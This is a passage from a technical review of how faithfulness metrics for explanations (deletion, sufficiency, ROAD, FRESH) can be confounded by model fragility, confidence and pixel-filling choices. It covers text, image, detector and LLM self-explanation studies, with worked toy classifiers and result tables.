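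The other robustness term, input gradient regularization, penalises the gradient that A2T uses to rank words, so that a slight change to any word hardly affects the model's error.

Both terms make the model's output smoother, which could improve the explanations themselves. When the output is smooth, the gradients that many attribution methods use are a better guide to the effect of a large change, such as removing a word.

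The third penalty, explanation-guided training, works in several steps. For each training text, Li and colleagues compute integrated gradients for the correct label and rank the tokens. They mask the lowest-ranked 15 per cent and run the model again on what remains. They then penalise the difference between the model's attention and the integrated gradients, both for the original text $x$ and for the masked text $\tilde{x}$:

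$$\mathcal{L}_{kl} = D_{KL}\big(att(x);\, IG(x)\big) + D_{KL}\big(att(\tilde{x});\, IG(x)\big)$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The penalty is meant to teach the model to attend to words that matter and ignore the rest. Because its target is integrated gradients, it also teaches attention to copy any mistakes in them. Li and colleagues say they do not assume integrated gradients are completely faithful.

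The full loss is a weighted sum, in which virtual adversarial training has much the largest weight of the three additions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{classify} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{gr} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{at} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{kl}$$

Training takes 2.1 times as long as usual, but accuracy hardly changes. For example, the F1 score falls from 96.9 to 96.1 on Yelp and rises from 91.1 to 91.3 on IMDB.

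### What the normalized scores measure

Li and colleagues use normalized versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which divide by the most that the probability could be expected to fall. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class on the full text, $p(0)$ the probability on a blank input, and $N = p(x) - p(0)$ the difference between them. With $r$ for the top-ranked words, the scores simplify to:

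$$\text{normalized comprehensiveness} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; p(x) - p(x \setminus r)\big)}{N}$$

$$\text{normalized sufficiency} = 1 - \frac{\max\big(0,\; p(x) - p(r)\big)}{N}$$

Higher scores are better on both metrics. A comprehensiveness of 0.6 means that deleting the top-ranked words caused 60 per cent of the fall that blanking the whole text would cause. A sufficiency of 0.6 means that keeping only those words avoided 60 per cent of that fall.

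Li and colleagues misdescribe the blank input, defining the zero term as the sufficiency of the input "where no token is erased". Taken literally, that would make $N$ zero and both scores undefined. The wording is almost certainly a slip, since *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022), the source of their experimental design, defines the term as a zeroed-out sequence. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020), the source of the normalization, also uses an empty input.

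Carton and colleagues introduced the division to correct for class bias. One of their models for detecting personal attacks in Wikipedia comments predicted "no attack" even for an empty input. An explanation containing no words therefore scored 0.971 on raw sufficiency for the comment "makes sense . have a good one .". Normalization removes the credit that an empty input already gets.

Dividing by $N$ does not correct for fragility. Classifiers A and B, the two linear models with the same explanation and different thresholds, happen to have the same $N$ of 0.79. The division turns their comprehensiveness scores of 0.15 and 0.44 into 0.19 and 0.56, so B still looks almost three times as faithful. It accounts for the total fall in probability but not for how soon the probability falls.

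It can also make scores unstable. If a model gives nearly the same probability to a blank input as to the full text, $N$ is close to zero, and a trivial change in probability can change the score a lot.

### Comprehensiveness against random deletion

Li and colleagues tested REGEX on SST, IMDB, Yelp and three sets of Amazon reviews (digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments). They deleted or kept the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and averaged the results. The table shows normalized comprehensiveness for an ordinary BERT classifier and then for REGEX. DeepLift scores words by comparing the network's internal activity with its activity on a blank input, and scaled attention multiplies each attention weight by its gradient.

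| Dataset | Random order | DeepLift | Scaled attention | Attention | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.19 → 0.22 | 0.25 → 0.52 | 0.39 → 0.56 | 0.22 → 0.41 | 0.26 → 0.43 |
| IMDB | 0.16 → 0.17 | 0.25 → 0.62 | 0.48 → 0.71 | 0.31 → 0.39 | 0.24 → 0.32 |
| Yelp | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.16 → 0.63 | 0.20 → 0.64 | 0.14 → 0.39 | 0.16 → 0.23 |
| Amazon music | 0.13 → 0.18 | 0.10 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.60 | 0.14 → 0.12 | 0.17 → 0.24 |
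| Amazon pantry | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0.15 → 0.52 | 0.42 → 0.50 | 0.31 → 0.14 | 0.25 → 0.17 |
| Amazon instruments | 0.26 → 0.16 | 0.29 → 0.56 | 0.52 → 0.58 | 0.26 → 0.22 | 0.29 → 0.19 |

On IMDB and Yelp, DeepLift's scores rose by 0.37 and 0.47, while the random-order scores changed by only 0.01 and −0.02. Deleting random words hurt these models about as much as before, which suggests that REGEX did not make them fragile in general.

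The random column can help identify a model that needs several particular words at once, but it cannot distinguish a model that relies on one word from a model that relies equally on all of them. If a model relies on a single word, deleting a random 10 per cent of the text removes that word one time in ten, so the model's probability falls by 10 per cent on average. A model that relies equally on every word, and whose probability falls in proportion, also loses 10 per cent. If a model needs five particular words to all be present, the same deletion breaks its prediction about 41 per cent of the time. Averaged over the amounts that Li and colleagues deleted, the first two models would score 0.17 in random order and the third about 0.47. The REGEX models scored 0.22, 0.17 and 0.10 on SST, IMDB and Yelp, so they do not resemble the third model.

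REGEX could still have raised DeepLift's scores by concentrating the models' reliance on a few words, which explanation-guided training encourages. A model can come to rely on fewer words without any change in its random-order score.

Some of the gain on IMDB probably comes from a more accurate ranking. Scaled attention scored 0.48 on the ordinary IMDB model, so the model already depended heavily on some words, and DeepLift, at 0.25, was missing them. After REGEX, the gap between the two methods shrank from 0.23 to 0.09. On Yelp, by contrast, the best of the five methods scored only 0.20 on the ordinary model and 0.64 on the REGEX model. Either all five methods had missed the important words before, or the model had come to depend on fewer of them. Measuring how evenly the attributions were spread, as Edin and colleagues suggest, would have helped decide between these explanations, but Li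 and colleagues did not measure this.

They tested robustness separately, with an attack that rewrites contractions and swaps names in IMDB reviews. Its success rate fell from 11.7 to 3.2 per cent. This agrees with the random column, but the attack leaves words like "wonderful" in place, so it reveals little about how the model responds when they are removed.

### Where the baseline figures came from

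The baseline scores match, to two decimal places, those that Chrysostomou and Aletras had already published. If Li and colleagues reused them, the comparison mixes two procedures. Chrysostomou and Aletras trained for three epochs (passes through the data) and deleted the top 2, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens, whereas Li and colleagues report using ten epochs and the five percentages listed above.

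The difference matters most for the random column. The older procedure deletes 20.5 per cent of tokens on average and the newer one 17.2 per cent, so an unchanged model would score about a sixth lower under the newer procedure. On IMDB, the score would fall from 0.16 to about 0.13, but the actual score was 0.17. The model could therefore have become slightly more fragile even though the random column stayed stable, but not by enough to explain DeepLift's gains, which the change in percentages would also have reduced.

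The effect of the extra training is harder to correct for. Carton and colleagues tracked RoBERTa models during training and found that the deletion scores kept fluctuating after accuracy had settled. They warn against comparing such scores across models without care, and other researchers have since taken this objection further.

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested models on reviews from a different source than their training data. They expected the explanations to become less faithful, but the scores often rose. For the model trained on Yelp, DeepLift's comprehensiveness was 0.16 on Yelp, 0.21 on SST and 0.23 on IMDB. The random-order scores, which they included for comparison, rose too, from 0.12 to 0.17 and 0.19, so DeepLift's lead over chance stayed at about 0.04. The model was reacting more strongly to any deletion in unfamiliar text. They therefore recommend trusting an attribution method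 on unfamiliar data only if it beats random order.

### The Amazon reviews

With REGEX, attention's comprehensiveness fell on all three Amazon review datasets, although the paper's abstract reports better scores "in all settings". On pantry goods it fell from 0.31 to 0.14, just below the random-order score of 0.15. The score for integrated gradients fell to 0.17 on the same dataset, while DeepLift's reached 0.52. REGEX had trained attention to agree with integrated gradients, and on this dataset deleting the words that either method ranked highest did about as much damage as deleting random words.

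Sufficiency has the opposite problem, because it rose for every method, including random order.

| Dataset | Random order | DeepLift | Scaled attention | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38 → 0.30 | 0.42 → 0.71 | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.42 → 0.48 |
| IMDB | 0.32 → 0.34 | 0.36 → 0.80 | 0.55 → 0.82 | 0.46 → 0.51 |
| Yelp | 0.23 → 0.35 | 0.29 → 0.82 | 0.32 → 0.82 | 0.31 → 0.59 |
| Amazon music | 0.34 → 0.50 | 0.31 → 0.66 | 0.56 → 0.73 | 0.34 → 0.55 |
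| Amazon pantry | 0.25 → 0.55 | 0.19 → 0.82 | 0.46 → 0.79 | 0.36 → 0.56 |
| Amazon instruments | 0.16 → 0.52 | 0.21 → 0.82 | 0.34 → 0.82 | 0.18 → 0.58 |

On musical instruments, attention's sufficiency rose from 0.18 to 0.58, but that of random words rose almost as much, from 0.16 to 0.52. Almost any handful of words had become enough for the model to recover much of its original confidence. DeepLift's lead over random words grew from 0.05 to 0.30, so at least part of its gain is real.

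Keeping a random 10 per cent of a text is the same as deleting a random 90 per cent. Random-order sufficiency therefore measures how heavy deletion affects the model, and random-order comprehensiveness measures the effect of lighter deletion. On pantry goods and instruments, both measures show that REGEX made the models less sensitive to losing words, and so less fragile.

Class imbalance may be partly responsible. Between 87 and 94 per cent of the reviews in each Amazon dataset belong to one class, so a model can usually be right by predicting that class from whatever words remain. If the model also predicts it for a blank input, $N$ will be small for most reviews and the normalized scores will be unreliable. Breaking the scores down by class would show how much this matters, but Li and colleagues do not do so.

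### Which penalties raised the scores

Li and colleagues also trained versions of REGEX without some of the penalties, though only on SST. This comparison avoids the doubt about the baseline because they trained all the versions themselves. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Version | Random order | DeepLift | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full REGEX | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
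| Without either robustness term | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Without virtual adversarial training | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Without the gradient penalty | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Without explanation-guided training | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

The robustness terms account for most of the rise in DeepLift's comprehensiveness, which was only 0.17 without them. Explanation-guided training added 0.08, but it also added 0.06 to the random-order score, so DeepLift's lead over random order barely changed. Explanation-guided training may also have improved F1, which was 85.2 without it and 89.7 with it.

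Fragility is harder to dismiss as an explanation on SST than on IMDB and Yelp. Adding the robustness terms raised the random-order score from 0.12 to 0.22, so the model did become more sensitive to deletion in general. But sensitivity alone should raise the important-first and random-order fidelity scores in similar proportion, as happened between classifiers A and B, where both tripled. On SST, DeepLift's score tripled while the random-order score did not quite double, which suggests that something else changed too.

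The two robustness terms also interact strangely. DeepLift's sufficiency was 0.42 with neither term, 0.31 or 0.32 with only one, and 0.71 with both. Li and colleagues suggest that the terms depend on each other, or that the scores vary between runs and are affected by off-distribution inputs. They don't report the spread of these scores, so random variation remains a real possibility.

### Classifiers trained only on the extracted words

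One way to avoid deletion scores is to train a new classifier on only the words an explanation selects. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) proposed a simple version called FRESH in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. An ordinary model processes the full texts, and an attribution method scores its input words. An extractor keeps the highest-scoring words and discards the rest. A separate classifier then learns the task from the extracts alone, and researchers measure its accuracy.

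The new classifier trains on short extracts, so they are not unusual inputs for it, as masked texts are for an ordinary model. The extract is also certain to contain everything the new classifier used, but it may not contain everything the original model used. Jain and colleagues say that the importance scores need not be faithful to the original model. FRESH therefore tests whether the selected words are informative about the label, not whether the original model relied on them.

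When the FRESH classifier used the words DeepLift chose, REGEX raised its F1 score from 84.4 to 87.3 on SST, from 87.2 to 87.6 on IMDB, and from 93.6 to 97.1 on Yelp. On IMDB, where the extracts contained 2 per cent of each review, or about five words, the words DeepLift chose were almost as informative before REGEX as after it. Yet DeepLift's comprehensiveness on IMDB rose from 0.25 to 0.62. Much of that rise probably reflects a change in how strongly the model depended on such words rather than in how informative they were.

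REGEX helped much more when the reviews came from a new source. For a model trained on SST and tested on IMDB, the FRESH classifier's F1 score with DeepLift's words rose from 64.0 to 81.1. This is some of the paper's best evidence that REGEX models pick out words with a general meaning, such as "excellent", over words specific to one dataset. Attention again did less well, and its score for the Yelp model tested on IMDB fell from 64.5 to 51.5, which is about what guessing would achieve.

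A high FRESH score can also be misleading. On Yelp, the REGEX model scored 96.1 when it read full reviews, and the classifier that saw only a tenth of each review did slightly better. The extractor chooses words using a model that has read the full review, so its choice can reveal that model's prediction. If a review contains both "great" and "dull", and the extractor passes on only "dull", the new classifier has an easier task than the original model had. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that a selection can encode a prediction in this way, and *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that words chosen only for their statistical link to the predicted label can pass a test meant to detect such encoding.

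FRESH and deletion scores often rank attribution methods differently. Chrysostomou and Aletras compared the two rankings across 18 pairings of training and test data, for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and found a significant correlation in only four of the 36 cases. In the REGEX results, the FRESH scores for integrated gradients and for a simpler gradient method are identical in every row, down to the standard deviations, so at least one of those columns is probably wrong.

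### Agreement between training runs

Li and colleagues also repeated Zafar and colleagues' test, in which models differ only in their random starting values. They trained four versions of each model and compared the top quarter of tokens in each version, ranked by scaled attention. The average overlap across the six pairs rose from 36 per cent for ordinary models to 49 per cent for REGEX. With RoBERTa it rose from 40 to 54 per cent.

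A method that always highlighted the same kinds of words would also produce high overlap, even if the models ignored those words. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing each trained model with one whose classification layers were random. The overlap between the two was about 20 per cent both with and without REGEX, so the extra agreement comes from something the models learned.

This result shows that explanations of REGEX models are easier to reproduce, which would help anyone who has to explain a model's decisions and later retrains it. The result is weaker evidence of faithfulness, since accurate explanations can also differ between runs. It also does not rule out concentration. If training pushes every model towards the same few strong words, their explanations will agree more often for that reason alone.

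### Training on the scores themselves: IvRA and ALIGN

REGEX never optimises a deletion score directly, but IvRA does. Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2024), in *IvRA*, add trainable weights to a language model's attention so that it gives an importance score for each word along with its prediction. They then train the model on one or more criteria, including comprehensiveness:

$$\mathcal{L}_{comp} = \mu + \max\big(-\mu,\; E(x) - E(x \setminus t)\big)$$

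$E$ is the model's error, measured against the class it predicted, and $t$ is the set of top-ranked words. The penalty disappears once removing those words raises the error by at least $\mu$, which Xie and colleagues set to 1. A model can achieve this by giving high scores to the words it relies on, or by becoming less certain whenever words are missing.

With the language model ELECTRA on IMDB, IvRA scored 0.323 on comprehensiveness and integrated gradients scored 0.148. Accuracy fell from 95.4 to 93.1 per cent, so the training had changed the model's predictions as well as its explanations. Xie and colleagues trained a separate model for sufficiency. Training for several criteria at once gave worse results on each than training for that one alone, so the best comprehensiveness and the best sufficiency come from different models. None of their faithfulness results includes a random-order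 control, which matters more here than it did for REGEX because IvRA rewards a model for reacting to deletion.

ALIGN, an image method from *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), keeps the two goals further apart. It trains a classifier alongside a small network, the masker, that marks the relevant part of each image. The masker is trained to maximise the classifier's confidence on the marked part minus its confidence on the rest. This difference equals raw comprehensiveness minus raw sufficiency, because the confidence on the full image cancels out. The classifier stays fixed during the masker's training steps, so it cannot become more fragile to improve the masker's score. These steps alternate with ones in which the classifier learns to predict the label and to produce heatmaps that match the mask.

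ALIGN had the best comprehensiveness of seven methods on four of eight image datasets, and the best sufficiency on three. On photographs from one wildlife camera, comprehensiveness rose from 35.6 with ordinary training to 51.7 with ALIGN, but sufficiency worsened from 13.8 to 19.8 (lower is better). Classifier B differs from classifier A in the same way, so the model may have become more fragile on those photographs. Hong and colleagues do not report a random-order control either, so it is impossible to tell whether it did.

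## Image models: pruning, adversarial training and the effect of confidence

ALIGN trains an image classifier and its explanations together. Other researchers change only the classifier's training, using adversarial training or pruning, which removes some of a network's weights to make it smaller and faster. They then explain the classifier with standard attribution methods and compare deletion scores. As with text, a higher score could mean better explanations or a network that is easier to disrupt. The scores are even harder to compare because they also depend on the model's confidence on the intact image.

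### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve plots the probability of the predicted class as an evaluator removes pixels, most important first. An insertion curve plots the same probability as the evaluator restores pixels to a blank or blurred image in the same order. Evaluators usually summarise each curve by the area under it. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), an explanation counts as more faithful if its deletion area is smaller or its insertion area is larger.

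If $P(q)$ is the probability after a share $q$ of the pixels has gone, then:

$$\text{deletion area} = \int_0^1 P(q)\,dq = P(0) - \text{average fall}$$

For a full deletion, AOPC is the average fall in the model's confidence, and the deletion area is the starting confidence minus that fall. The two scores therefore always rank explanations the same way for one model and one image, but they can disagree across models. Suppose one model starts at 0.95 and falls by 0.40 on average, while another starts at 0.60 and falls by 0.30. The first has the better AOPC, but the second has the better (lower) deletion area, at 0.30 against 0.55. Neither score shows which model has the more accurate explanation.

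The evaluator also has to fill the removed pixels, for example with black, grey or a blurred copy of the image. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that this choice strongly affects the scores and the ranking of attribution methods. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) adds that results depend on the size of the removed regions and on whether the evaluator tracks the predicted class or the correct one.

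### How ROAD removes pixels

ROAD ("Remove and Debias") fills the gaps less conspicuously. Rong, Leemann and colleagues designed it after finding that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class, as they report in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). They trained a network to classify images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, using only the masks that show which pixels are missing. It reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network that saw the full images.

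ROAD replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours get a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, ROAD solves for all their values together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot easily recognise the filled pixels. The evaluator records the model's accuracy over many images as more pixels are replaced, and rates an explanation as more faithful if accuracy drops more steeply.

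Rong and colleagues tested ROAD by ranking eight attribution methods, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01 with a fixed fill value and 0.58 with ROAD's fill. This is good evidence that ROAD compares attribution methods more consistently, but the experiment did not test whether ROAD can compare differently trained models.

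ROAD also remains sensitive to the shape of the mask. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that blurring a heatmap usually makes accuracy fall further under ROAD, although blurring adds no information about the model. A likely reason is that blurring makes ROAD remove pixels in clumps. Averaging neighbours can restore scattered pixels quite well but not the middle of a large gap.

### Pruned traffic-sign classifiers

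In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) used ROAD to compare ordinary training, adversarial training and pruning for vehicle vision systems. They trained two image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, on LISA, a dataset with 47 types of US traffic sign. They also trained VGG-16 on GTSRB, which has 43 types of German sign.

They pruned between 10 and 20 per cent of each network by removing the smallest weights within each layer, the smallest weights across the whole network, or whole structures such as filters. They applied each method before training, after training, and after training with 50 more epochs following the pruning to recover accuracy. They explained the networks with plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image.

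The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a range where there were several versions, and describes the ROAD curves for plain gradients.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial | Pruned | ROAD curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, LISA | 97.6 | 97.5 | 91.3–95.4 | Steeper for all pruned networks but one |
| VGG-16, GTSRB | 99.2–99.9 | 98.6–99.2 | 94.4–99.9 | Ordinary and pruned overlap; adversarial least steep |
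| ResNet-18, LISA | 98.3 | 84.2 | 89.1–99.4 | Adversarial steepest until half the pixels are gone, then pruned; ordinary almost flat |

Suwal and colleagues plot the accuracy drops but give no numbers, so the size of the advantage is unclear. On LISA with VGG-16, the advantage appears mainly while the first 40 per cent of pixels are being removed. They conclude that pruning "consistently enhances interpretability", but the overlap on GTSRB is an exception.

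Suwal and colleagues suggest that pruning makes a network rely on a smaller set of critical features, but their own measurements give this little support. They computed the Gini index of each heatmap, which is 0 when importance is spread evenly over the pixels and 1 when a single pixel has all of it. On LISA with VGG-16, pruning after training changed the index by at most 0.01, and pruning before training lowered it by 0.04 to 0.25, so the heatmaps were no more concentrated than without pruning. They acknowledge this and argue that pruning instead makes the heatmaps highlight more relevant parts of the image, such as the outline of a pedestrian.

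### Did pruning remove redundancy?

Losing redundancy would also make the curves steeper. Suppose an ordinary network can recognise a stop sign by its shape, colour or lettering, while a pruned network has kept only the ability to use the lettering. Removing the letters changes the pruned network's answer but not the ordinary network's. The pruned network will therefore have the steeper curve, even if the heatmaps describe both networks accurately.

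Removing pixels at random would help detect this. If random removal has a 40 per cent chance of destroying each cue, independently of the others, the pruned network fails 40 per cent of the time. The ordinary network fails only 6.4 per cent of the time, because all three cues must be gone. A better heatmap, by contrast, would leave the curve for random removal unchanged. Suwal and colleagues do not mention removing pixels at random, although ROAD needs no retraining and the test would have taken little compute.

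Without a random curve for comparison, the almost flat curve of the ordinary ResNet is hard to interpret. Suwal and colleagues infer from it that the explanations are unfaithful. But a network that can recognise a sign from ROAD's smoothed reconstruction would also have a flat curve, however good its heatmap. If the random curve were flat too, the network's tolerance of the reconstruction would be the more likely reason.

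Most of the accuracy figures fit with fragility. On LISA, pruning lowered VGG-16's accuracy by 2 to 6 points, and the pruned networks had steeper curves. On GTSRB, some pruned networks lost no accuracy, and the curves overlapped. The ResNet with the steepest early drop was also the least accurate. However, one pruned ResNet was more accurate than the original, at 99.4 per cent, and still lost accuracy faster as more of the pixels chosen by integrated gradients were removed.

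Research on pruning and robustness is also divided. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) found that pruned networks lost more accuracy than unpruned ones on corrupted and adversarial images, with noise among the most damaging corruptions. This could matter for ROAD, which adds noise to the pixels it fills. But *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs* (2024) found that networks with pruned weights or filters were at least as robust to corruption as the originals. It is therefore plausible, but not certain, that the traffic-sign networks lost redundancy.

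The shapes of the heatmaps may also have affected the results. Suwal and colleagues describe the pruned networks' heatmaps as less noisy. If the important pixels were also closer together, ROAD would have removed larger patches and restored less of each sign. A comparison with random removal would not reveal this, because random removal scatters the gaps. A useful extra control would be to remove pixels using a different image's heatmap, which keeps the clumps but breaks their connection with the sign.

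### Adversarially trained image classifiers

Adversarial training did not help on GTSRB, but it sometimes raises ROAD scores on other images. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) tested it on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten classes of larger photographs). The paper summarised each ROAD curve as an AOPC, where higher is better. The table shows the change from ordinary to adversarial training.

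| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | ROAD score, plain gradients | ROAD score, integrated gradients | Gini index, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9 → 79.9 | 0.22 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.31 | 0.77 → 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 → 80.5 | 0.20 → 0.23 | 0.42 → 0.49 | 0.61 → 0.71 |
| ImageNette | 96.3 → 70.8 | 0.13 → 0.13 | 0.33 → 0.40 | 0.63 → 0.66 |

The heatmaps became more concentrated on all three datasets, but the ROAD score rose clearly on only two, and mostly with integrated gradients. Making heatmaps more concentrated is evidently not enough to raise the score.

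Bhusal and colleagues computed the scores on 1,000 images per dataset that all the models they compared had classified correctly. This is a sensible precaution because every curve then starts at 100 per cent accuracy despite the large differences between the models, but it doesn't equalise their margins. Classifiers A and B, the linear models with the same explanation, both label the review correctly, but B is much closer to its threshold. Similarly, a model that has lost 10 or 25 points of accuracy may have only a narrow margin on many of the images it still classifies correctly. The table of ROAD scores has no random-order row with which to check this.

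The adversarially trained models were much harder to attack, and on CIFAR-10 their accuracy under attack rose from 4.8 to 54.3 per cent. But as with text, a model that resists small changes to its input may still be sensitive to having parts of that input removed.

In a separate test of plausibility rather than faithfulness, 65 graduate students rated how much each heatmap made them trust the classification. The average rating rose from 2.02 to 3.08 out of 5 with adversarial training.

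### Saturated scores in deepfake detection

Confidence affects deletion curves even when nobody retrains the model. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026) studied detectors that estimate the probability that a picture of a face is fake. It compared results across fakes from 20 generators, not across 20 separately trained detectors. On generators that the detector handled well, its scores were saturated, meaning they were so close to 1 that they had almost no room to rise, and the evidence could weaken a lot without lowering them much.

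Biswas's first analysis, which used deletion curves, ranked the generators in the opposite order to every other measure, probably because of how deletion area is calculated. If a detector's score starts near 1 and stays there, the area under the curve is large, which counts as unfaithful. A detector that misses most fakes starts with a low score, so its area is small and counts as faithful whatever its heatmap shows.

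Biswas replaced the curve with a rank correlation. The new test divides each image into an 8 × 8 grid and removes one patch at a time, restoring it before removing the next. It compares two rankings of the 64 patches, one by importance in the heatmap and one by how much removing the patch changes the fake-probability. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to combine the network's internal feature maps. On this test, faithfulness rose with the detector's ability to tell real faces from fakes (correlation of 0.94 across the generators).

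The rank correlation ignores the size of the changes. Classifiers A and B both get a perfect score, because in each one "superb" has the highest weight and deleting it causes the largest fall. The rank correlation therefore removes the advantage B gained from its threshold.

Saturation can still affect the new measure, although Biswas claims it cannot. If removing any one patch hardly changes the score, tiny disturbances can determine the ranking. Redundancy causes the same problem. Covering only the letters of a stop sign barely affects a network that can also use the shape and colour, so even an accurate heatmap may get a low correlation. The pruned network that relies on lettering alone would do better, so a rank correlation can still favour a model because it has lost the ability to use other evidence.

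The link with detection ability is also hard to separate from confidence, because the detector's average starting score and its ability had a correlation of 0.998 across generators. Almost any effect of a low starting score would therefore look like an effect of low ability. Comparing images with equal starting scores would help to separate the two.

### Pedestrian detections with equal starting confidence

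*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) makes this kind of comparison with one fixed detector, YOLOv8s, on 300 pedestrians from each of two driving datasets, PIE and JAAD. It explains each detection with D-RISE, which repeatedly covers random parts of the image and gives high importance to regions that tend to be visible when the detection is strong. The deletion curve plots the detector's confidence multiplied by how well its box overlaps the original one.

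Deletion area rose with the starting value of this response (correlation 0.82 in JAAD and 0.70 in PIE). In PIE, the average area was 0.083 for the third of pedestrians with the lowest confidence and 0.200 for the third with the highest. A smaller area counts as more faithful, so taken at face value, these results would mean that the detector's weakest detections have the best explanations.

Florez-Zela therefore sorted the detections into five bins by starting response and compared the datasets within each bin. In the three middle bins, which cover responses from 0.2 to 0.8, PIE's area was still larger by 0.034, 0.043 and 0.048. Within those bins, the datasets' average starting responses differed by at most 0.013, so starting confidence explains little of the gap.

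The study took each detection's original confidence from the full video frame but ran the deletion test on a crop around the pedestrian. Among the least confident detections, full-frame confidence barely correlated with deletion area, while the response on the crop still correlated strongly with it. Researchers who group detections into confidence bins should therefore bin them by the value at which the deletion curve starts.

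Detections with the same starting value can still differ in fragility. JAAD's smaller areas could mean that D-RISE explains those detections better, or that they collapse sooner whichever pixels are removed, as might happen when pedestrians are partly hidden or poorly lit. Florez-Zela lists occlusion and lighting among the remaining confounds, but describes no control that removes pixels in random order.

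A second attribution method, EigenCAM, provides a partial check. It builds its heatmap from the main pattern of activity in one layer of the detector. Its areas were much larger than those of D-RISE, averaging 0.350 against 0.112. If JAAD's detections were generally more fragile, EigenCAM should show a gap as well. It showed gaps of 0.040 and 0.061 in two of the three middle bins, about the same size as for D-RISE, and none in the other. The EigenCAM gaps were not statistically significant, so general fragility remains a real possibility.

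### A fragile classifier with the same confidence

Two classifiers can be equally confident and still need different numbers of deletions to change their labels. A third linear classifier, C, is applied to the same four-word review as A and B, but it doubles every weight, giving 4 to "superb" and 2 to each other word, and has a threshold of 6.5. The full review exceeds both A's and C's thresholds by 3.5, so both start with the same probability of "positive". Yet deleting "superb" alone changes C's label, while A's label changes only after three deletions.

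In the table, the deletion area is the average probability over the full review and the four deletion steps.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Deletion area, important first (lower is better) | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Deletion area, random order | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Rank correlation between importance and effect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

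A comparison at equal confidence would pair A with C, and C's explanation would score as much more faithful, although both explanations are exact. The rank correlation correctly gives the explanations equal scores, but it doesn't show that C is brittle, whereas the random-order area does. An evaluator who wants to assess both the explanation and the model therefore needs at least two measurements.

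*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) instead normalizes the areas under the curves, on the grounds that models whose probabilities are calibrated differently cannot be compared directly.

### Changing the model and the explanation method together

Another problem with comparing network designs is that the usual explanation method often changes with the design. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, compared four networks that classify defects on semiconductor wafers. They used Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, to explain the predictions of a small vision transformer, and Grad-CAM for the other three networks. The transformer had a deletion area of 0.211, while the others ranged from 0.432 to 0.525.

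When all four networks were explained with RISE, the classifier version of D-RISE, the areas fell to between 0.091 and 0.130 and the transformer lost its lead. Most of the original gap therefore came from the explanation methods. If the transformer had simply been more fragile, it should have kept an advantage under RISE.

The result also depended on how the removed pixels were filled. The first comparison set them to zero, which is the background value in these images. When they were blurred instead, the transformer's area with Attention Rollout rose to 0.693, and one of the Grad-CAM networks ranked first with 0.559. Jia and colleagues therefore treat each score as specific to a combination of model, explanation method and way of removing pixels.

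## Language models trained to explain their own answers

When a chatbot answers a question and then explains its answer in words, researchers call the explanation a self-explanation. Jia and colleagues could use the same method to explain all their image networks, but a self-explanation comes from the network that gave the answer. Training a model to explain itself better can also change how it answers, and either change can raise its score on a test that edits the input and compares the answers.

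### Training on the most influential word

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, an open chat model. They used three tasks: judging whether a tweet is positive or negative (Sentiment140), judging whether one sentence implies another (SNLI), and sorting news headlines into four topics (AGNews).

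The models explained their answers in three styles. In the attribution style, the model names the most important word. In the redaction style, it repeats the text with that word replaced by "[REDACTED]". In the counterfactual style, it edits one word in a way that should change its answer. Doi and colleagues then made the edit that each explanation implied and gave the model the new text in a separate conversation. They counted the explanation as faithful if the answer changed. This check comes from *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024). For the first two styles, the check is an erasure test with a single deletion.

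Nobody knows the correct explanations in advance, so Doi and colleagues built likely ones from the model's behaviour. For each text $x$ with predicted label $\hat{y}$, they redacted every word $w$ in turn and measured the fall in the label's probability:

$$I(w \mid x) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{-w})$$

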